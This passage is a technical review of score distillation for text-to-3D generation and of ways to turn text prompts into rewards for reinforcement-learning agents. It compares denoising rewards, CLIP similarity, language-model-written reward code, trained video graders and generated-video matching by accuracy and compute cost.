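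Newer methods still treat these faults as open problems. Some use negative prompts, which describe what the picture should not show. *Target-Balanced Score Distillation* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that negative prompts either improve the texture only a little or improve it a lot but distort the shape, so its method adjusts the balance between the two during optimization. Another remedy, described in *Stable Score Distillation* (2025), is to start at high noise levels and lower them gradually, as ordinary image generation does. In picture editing, researchers have also subtracted the SDS correction for the original picture from the correction for the edited one, to cancel the errors they share.

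### Loss of diversity

Poole and colleagues found that changing the random seed made little difference to DreamFusion's objects. They suspect this is because score distillation is mode-seeking and the distribution of noised images has few separate peaks at high noise levels. If one peak attracts most starting points, different seeds usually lead to the same result.

VSD addresses the lack of variety by optimizing several objects at once as samples from a distribution. In theory, the objects become samples from the ideal distribution once the optimization converges, but Wang, Lu and colleagues had the computing resources to optimize at most four at a time. *Dive3D* (2025) attributes the lack of variety to the Kullback–Leibler divergence itself and replaces it with a measure of how much two distributions' gradients differ.

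Maximizing return reduces the variety of an agent's behavior even if the reward is perfect. If kneeling on one knee scores 0.80 and kneeling on both scores 0.79, the best policy always kneels on one knee. This is harmless when any kneeling pose is acceptable. Separate training runs may still end in different poses, since which pose an agent finds first can depend on chance.

### The Janus fault

Text-to-3D generation can produce an object with a front on more than one side, such as a dog with a face on every side. This is called the Janus problem, after the two-faced Roman god. *Structural Energy-Guided Sampling for View-Consistent Text-to-3D* (2025) identifies uneven viewpoints in the training images as a key cause. People mostly photograph animals from the front, so the model assigns higher probability to front views than to back views.

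Wang, Xu and colleagues explain why SDS turns this preference into extra faces. It raises the probability of each view separately, and no term in the objective compares the views with one another. Suppose that 75% of dog pictures show the front and 25% the back, and that half of the cameras are behind the dog. A correct dog has an average negative log-probability of

−½ (log 0.75 + log 0.25) = 0.84,

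while a dog with two faces has −log 0.75 = 0.29. The two-faced dog is the better solution by this measure, so more iterations would not correct it.

Entropic score distillation, the proposed remedy, adds a reward for variety among the views. It minimizes the average negative log-probability minus λ times the entropy of the distribution of views. This entropy is log 2, or 0.69, for the correct dog and zero for the two-faced one. With λ = 1, the correct dog's score falls from 0.84 to 0.14, below the two-faced dog's 0.29. With λ = 0.5, it falls only to 0.49, so the two-faced dog still has the better score. The entropy term can therefore be too weak if frontal pictures are common enough.

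In practice, the method resembles VSD but mixes two predictions from the second network, one made with the camera position and one without it. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested it on 120 prompts and had people judge whether each object was a success. SDS succeeded on 18 prompts (15.0%), VSD on 23 (19.2%) and the entropic method on 67 (55.8%). The entropic method's improvement is far too large to be chance, although almost half of its objects still failed. A λ of about 0.5 worked best, because λ = 1 removed the extra faces but made the texture less realistic.

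DreamFusion's own remedy is simpler: it adds "front view", "side view", "back view" or "overhead view" to the prompt, depending on where the camera is. Without these words, a bulldog in a pirate hat came out flat and with several faces. In one of Poole and colleagues' tests, a CLIP model had to pick the right caption for the unlit colour renderings. The version without the view words scored highest, so the test did not detect its badly formed shapes.

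A related fault is a picture of the object painted on a flat surface, which becomes apparent when the colours are removed. Poole and colleagues compared DreamFusion with their own version of Dream Fields, an earlier method that optimizes a NeRF with CLIP similarity. A CLIP model that neither method had used in training picked the right caption for 78.6% of Dream Fields' coloured renderings and 75.1% of DreamFusion's. Without colours, the figures were 1.3% and 42.5%. Dream Fields had raised its CLIP score almost entirely through surface colour. DreamFusion does better partly because it sometimes renders the object in plain white during training, which stops it from painting the object on a flat surface.

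Wang, Xu and colleagues note that other researchers have added an adversarial loss to score distillation. With this loss, a second network learns to distinguish the renderings from a set of target pictures while the object is optimized. Others replace the text-to-image model with one trained on several views of the same object, so that the model itself can detect whether the views agree.

*Stratified Multi-View Aggregation for Score Distillation* (2026) keeps the original model and averages the SDS correction over several views per step, without increasing the total number of network runs. It argues that using one view at a time can't reveal when views disagree. However, averaging corrections computed separately for each view mainly makes the estimated gradient less random. In the dog example, the two-faced dog would still have the better average, so this approach may help the optimization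 avoid a poor path without changing which solution is best.

### A gradient for every pixel, or one number

SDS gives a separate correction for each of the 12,288 colour values in a 64 by 64 picture, while TADPoLe gives the agent one number per frame. The agent has to discover by trial which movements raise that number. DreamFusion uses about 60,000 renderings per object across four chips, and TADPoLe's agents train on 2 million frames. This comparison is rough, because an agent also has to learn to control a body.

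Reinforcement learning also needs the value of an objective, whereas SDS provides only a gradient. Computing the divergence would require log p(xₜ | y), which the network does not output. A reward must therefore use a different quantity, such as the squared denoising error or TADPoLe's two terms.

Using the denoising error as a reward brings back the loss that Poole and colleagues had abandoned. They left the network's Jacobian out of the gradient, but a reward is a single number and has no Jacobian term to remove. If the reward is the denoising error alone, it favours plain frames, as the abandoned loss did.

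The reward could also favour an image that never appears in the training data. In the two-picture example, at the noise level where α = σ, the average denoising error is 0.45 for either real picture but 0.39 for the point halfway between them. An agent rewarded at that level would do best by rendering the midpoint. At level 100, the real pictures have much lower error than the midpoint, so an agent's behaviour could depend on which noise levels the reward includes.

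### A denoising error as a reward for motion

The most direct test of a score-distillation loss as a reward uses joint movements instead of pictures. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, trained a small diffusion model on recorded human motion and used it to reward simulated humanoids. Its input is a window of ten frames, each described by the body's velocity, the joint rotations and the positions of the hands and feet. The reward is

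r = exp(−w · average of ‖ε̂ᵢ − εᵢ‖²),

where the average covers levels 8, 15 and 22 of a model with 50 noise levels, and w is a fixed weight. It lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when the model predicts the noise accurately. The diffusion model stays frozen, and a separate reward usually specifies the task, such as reaching a location or dodging a ball.

The method has no unconditional error to subtract, so it rewards motion for being probable. Rewarding probable images would favour an empty floor, but rewarding probable motion is the aim here, because the reward is supposed to make any movement look like the recordings. The task reward can prevent the agent from choosing whichever motion is most probable overall.

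Mu and colleagues found that choosing noise levels at random made the reward unreliable, because the denoising error varies greatly between levels. They used a fixed set of levels instead and divided the error at each one by its running average. The error at low levels was very sensitive to jitter, while medium levels were better at correcting larger faults. They warn that too much noise may encourage "generic or averaged behaviors", which matches the halfway point in the example.

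They report motion about as good as that from adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to distinguish the agent's motion from recordings. One model, trained on over 20 hours of motion in 100 styles, could reward any of those styles, and blending two of its predictions produced a new style. With a prior trained on only three seconds of walking, jogging and running, a humanoid could follow a wide range of target speeds and change gait on its own. Training took longer, at 11.5 hours for one task against 6.2 hours for the adversarial method, although the diffusion model also covered many more styles.

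These results show that a frozen denoising model can reward natural movement, but not that an image model can. Mu and colleagues write that TADPoLe's agents follow their prompts but often move unnaturally. Mu and colleagues' own model took joint positions and velocities as input, was trained on recorded human motion, and did not have to interpret a sentence. Any of these differences could explain why it produced more natural movement.

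Related methods also work without pictures. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Anish Diwan trained a model on noisy versions of expert motion and gradually switched between its rewards for different noise levels. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) keeps the SMP model frozen and adds a small network that adapts its reward to the situation.

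### Which faults can reach an agent

Motion models provide evidence about averaged behaviour and noisy rewards, but not about faults that depend on a camera. The following expectations for rewards based on images are therefore mostly inferences from DreamFusion.

**Over-saturation** should be rare, because an agent can't repaint its body or the scenery. It can change the picture's colours only indirectly, for example by covering some of the grass or casting a shadow. TADPoLe also doesn't train the agent to match a picture exaggerated by a guidance weight of 100.

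**Over-smoothing** could reappear as a compromise between two poses. In the one-dimensional example, SDS moves towards the halfway point once α/σ falls below about 1.5. At level 450, the equivalent ratio is about 0.7 for the earlier hand example and 7 for the body. A plain denoising error at that level might therefore favour a half-closed hand over either a fist or an open palm, but it would not favour a pose halfway between kneeling and standing. Small details are therefore worth testing, though they may not fail under TADPoLe, whose reward is not a plain denoising error.

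**Mode seeking** is the failure that can most easily affect an agent. The agent may settle on the pose that the model scores highest among those that fit the prompt, so it could stand still even when the prompt describes a movement. VSD's remedy would be to train a second model on the agent's own frames and reduce the reward for behaviour the agent already shows often. SMILING, an earlier method that Mu and colleagues discuss, uses a similar objective for controllers, but it needs diffusion models trained for each task. Repeated retraining would also change the reward while the agent is learning from it.

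The simulator fixes the shape of a humanoid's body, so the **Janus fault** can't give it a second face. But the agent can still turn to face the camera. If the model was trained on more frontal pictures of people kneeling, this may raise the score without improving the pose. A prompt such as "a person kneeling, side view" would reward a different orientation, provided the model responds to those words.

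Occlusion may be the more serious camera problem for a robot arm. Poole and colleagues point out that many different 3D scenes produce the same picture, and a fixed camera would not show a gap between the gripper and the handle. DreamFusion also has to confine the object to a sphere, because otherwise the NeRF can fill the space right in front of the camera. An arm could similarly dominate the frame by moving close to the lens, if its reach and the camera's position allowed it.

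DreamFusion addresses many of these problems by moving the camera, and Poole and colleagues found that a wide range of camera positions was critical for coherent objects. One could also render each of an agent's frames from a random angle, with no extra runs of the diffusion model. The reward would vary more from step to step, but the agent could no longer raise it by turning towards one particular camera. To test whether this matters, one could train agents on the same prompt with fixed cameras 90 degrees apart and check whether the direction they face changes with the camera.

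## Other ways to get a reward from a sentence

The main ways to turn a prompt into a reward without a diffusion model's noise predictions are to compare frames with the prompt using CLIP, to have a language model write the reward as code, to train a model that grades videos of robots, or to generate a video of the task and reward the agent for matching it. In the table, "extra data" means data beyond the underlying model's general training data.

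| Reward | What the text is compared with | Extra data | Computation | Marks completion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising reward | One frame or a short window | None | Two network runs per frame or window | No |
| CLIP similarity | One frame | None | One network run per frame | No |
| Reward code | The simulator's state, through a formula | A description of the simulator | Simple arithmetic per step | Yes, if the code tests for it |
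| Trained grader | A video of the whole episode | Tens of thousands of scored videos | One run of a large model per episode | Yes, with its top score |
| Generated video | A video made from the text, which the agent then has to match | Usually robot videos | Video generation, then image comparisons | Only by resemblance |

### CLIP similarity with a baseline prompt

VLM-RM's cosine reward also depends on features unrelated to the task, such as how much the figure looks like a robot. Rocamonde and colleagues tested a correction that uses a second prompt to describe the scene without the task. For the task prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling", this baseline prompt is "a humanoid robot".

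Let s, g and b be the embeddings of the frame, the task prompt and the baseline prompt, each scaled to length 1. Let L be the line through g and b, and let proj(s) be the point on L nearest to s. The corrected reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α of the noise formula). With α = 0, it reduces to the plain cosine. To see what a larger α does, split the squared distance from s to g into a part along the line, d₁², and a part at right angles to it, d₂². Then

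R = 1 − ½ [d₁² + (1 − α)² d₂²].

Raising α therefore keeps the difference between "a humanoid robot" and "a humanoid robot kneeling" at full strength and shrinks the influence of everything else. In this invented example, the standing figure looks more like a robot than the kneeling one does:

| Frame | d₁² | d₂² | R, α = 0 | R, α = 0.5 | R, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 0.017 | 1.515 | 0.234 | 0.802 | 0.992 |
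| Standing | 0.068 | 1.441 | 0.246 | 0.786 | 0.966 |

The plain cosine prefers the standing frame, and both corrected rewards prefer the kneeling one.

The line between two text embeddings may not capture everything about kneeling, so α = 1 can discard useful information. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values of α gave better rewards than 0 or 1. They judged the rewards by EPIC distance, which for a task like this is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the reward and human labels of whether each frame shows kneeling. The correction helped at every model size, and small models benefited most.

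Their humanoid results don't depend on it, though. With α = 0, the humanoid succeeded in every trial at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of trials at putting its hands on its hips, and in none at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. For each task, Rocamonde and colleagues tested the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs, so the perfect scores don't show how often a new training run would succeed. One of the authors judged the trials.

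In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) also found that larger CLIP-type models gave more accurate rewards and more capable agents. In Rocamonde and colleagues' kneeling task, EPIC distance improved smoothly with model size, but only the largest model produced a successful agent. A modest improvement in how a reward ranks frames can apparently determine whether training works.

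### Code that reads the simulator's state

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions as code. GPT-4 received an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position", Python classes describing the simulator's objects and sensors, and a list of useful functions. The system ran the code and returned any error messages to GPT-4 for correction, which lowered the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. The agent then trained with the generated reward function as it would with a hand-written one.

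Such code can reward an arm for approaching a door handle, then for increasing the door's angle, and finally for opening the door. It can detect exactly when the task is complete if the language model chooses the right test. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents trained on the generated code did about as well as agents trained on experts' formulas, or better, even though Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the experts' formulas.

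Text2Reward also taught six movements to two simulated bodies, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". The researchers judged 100 trials of each movement themselves and counted 94% to 100% as successful. The movements included front and back flips, which a reward for single frames could not specify. Luo and colleagues found that Text2Reward failed on the humanoid, but they used GPT-3.5 and a more complicated body, and either could explain the difference.

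People can also correct the code after watching the trained agent. The instruction to lie down didn't specify which way up the ant should be, so a user added this in a second instruction and GPT-4 rewrote the reward. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of feedback raised success from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had started with an example from another task. Feedback helped less when GPT-4 had started without an example.

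The main limitation is that the code needs the simulator's state. When Xie and colleagues moved their policies to a real arm, they had to estimate object positions using a depth camera and a program that outlines objects in images.

### Models trained to grade robot videos

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models to grade a whole episode from its video and instruction. The grade runs from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met), and 4 means one minor requirement is unmet. The models are 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model that answers questions about images and video.

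Large collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes, so a model trained on them doesn't learn to recognize failure. Lee and colleagues turned successful videos into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. With a new instruction, for example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. Another model checked the labels. Adding human-scored successes and failures from RoboArena, a collection of robot evaluations, brought the total to 45,072 training examples.

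The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 episodes with human-verified labels. The table shows the average error in grade for some of the 22 models (lower is better). The last column covers only RoboArena, where the failures are real.

| Model | All episodes | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
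| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before this training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The extra training lowered the 8B model's error by 0.227 overall but by only 0.079 on RoboArena. The rest of the benchmark contains failures made by the same relabelling and cutting as the training data, so part of the overall gain may come from training on failures made the same way. A test of the 4B model supports this, since removing the artificial failures from its training data raised its overall error from 0.845 to 1.450 but barely changed its RoboArena error (0.806 against 0.797). The ranking also covers only models available by January 2026.

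The more important test is whether the grades can be used to train a robot. Lee and colleagues further trained a policy that already had some skill, using a real WidowX arm for 6,000 steps per task and giving a reward only at the end of each episode. They then ran 20 trials per policy.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
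| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward leads Gemini by two and a half to three standard errors on each task, counting only the variation between trials. Its gap to human judgement is less certain, at five trials out of 20 on one task and two on the other. In separate simulations, graders with lower error on held-out episodes produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

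Grading an episode once, at the end, also removes the incentive to hover. An arm that rests on the handle might get a grade of 2 or 3, but it doesn't collect that grade at every step. The agent can still exploit grading mistakes.

### Matching a generated video

*TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates eight frames of the task from a description and the agent's first camera image. The reward measures how closely the current view resembles the generated frames reached so far and how far along the sequence the agent is. It also includes a bonus when the view is similar enough to the last generated frame, and a term that encourages exploration.

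TeViR trained its video model on 30 expert videos per task from each of three camera angles. Its agents learned Meta-World tasks without the simulator's success signal, but on some, such as pressing a button, they did not reach 100% success. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents learning behaviour that only approximated the generated video. Resemblance to the video's last frame is therefore weaker evidence of completion than the simulator's check.

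Of these studies, only *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* makes a direct comparison with TADPoLe. On five difficult Meta-World tasks, TADPoLe did worse than the other baselines, and on the bin-picking task its arm never touched the puck. The paper plots TADPoLe's returns but doesn't list the numbers. GenReward, the paper's own method, reached a return of 822 on bin picking, compared with 398 for the simulator's hand-written dense reward alone.

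GenReward adds its scores to that hand-written reward, so the comparison is fair only if TADPoLe's agents received the hand-written reward too. The size of the gain is also puzzling. The program adds the similarity to the generated video only once every 128 steps, with a weight of 0.01, so in a 256-step episode it can contribute at most about 0.02 to a return in the hundreds. The goal-image part of the reward has no such limit and may account for more of the gain.

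### The cost of scoring 2 million steps

TADPoLe makes 4 million noise predictions per policy, and each requires a run of Stable Diffusion's main network, which has 866 million parameters. At about 10 milliseconds per run, the speed of Li and colleagues' diffusion classifier, the predictions would take about 11 hours, plus the time to encode the frames. Luo and colleagues used an older graphics card and scored frames as the simulator produced them, so their runs were probably slower.

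VLM-RM needs 2 million runs of CLIP's image encoder and a single encoding of the prompt. At the same assumed 10 milliseconds per run, this would take 5.6 hours. The ratio depends on the models and image sizes, but a denoising reward probably takes a few times as much compute as CLIP similarity. The largest CLIP model also needs a lot of compute, and Rocamonde and colleagues spread its runs and the rendering over four graphics cards.

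A grader's model is much larger but runs far less often. Two million steps in episodes of 300 make about 6,700 episodes, so even at five seconds per grade, grading would take just over nine hours. Generated-video rewards use most of their compute before the agent starts training. Training TeViR's video model took about 20 hours on one GPU, and adapting GenReward's took seven days on 16 larger ones. Reward code takes almost no compute per step.

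### Which reward to use in 2026

The denoising reward is still useful for poses and gaits when there are no example videos and the agent is trained from scratch. For poses, CLIP similarity is the natural first choice because it takes less compute and TADPoLe's lead over it was uncertain. Video-TADPoLe had a clearer lead over a CLIP-type video model on walking.

If the simulator provides joint positions, as Luo and colleagues' simulators do, reward code written by a current language model might do better than either. The denoising reward is more likely to keep its advantage when only the rendered picture is available.

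For manipulation, trained graders now appear to work better than diffusion rewards. RoboReward's grades raised success on a real arm by 45 and 70 points, while adding TADPoLe's score to the success signal lowered average success in simulation. The robots, tasks and learning algorithms were different, so we can't tell from these results how much better trained graders are.

Lee and colleagues' robot also began with a policy that sometimes succeeded. An agent that starts with random movements might get a grade of 1 in every episode and have nothing to learn from. A score at every step could help such an agent, and TADPoLe's may have helped the four agents that learned to open the door.
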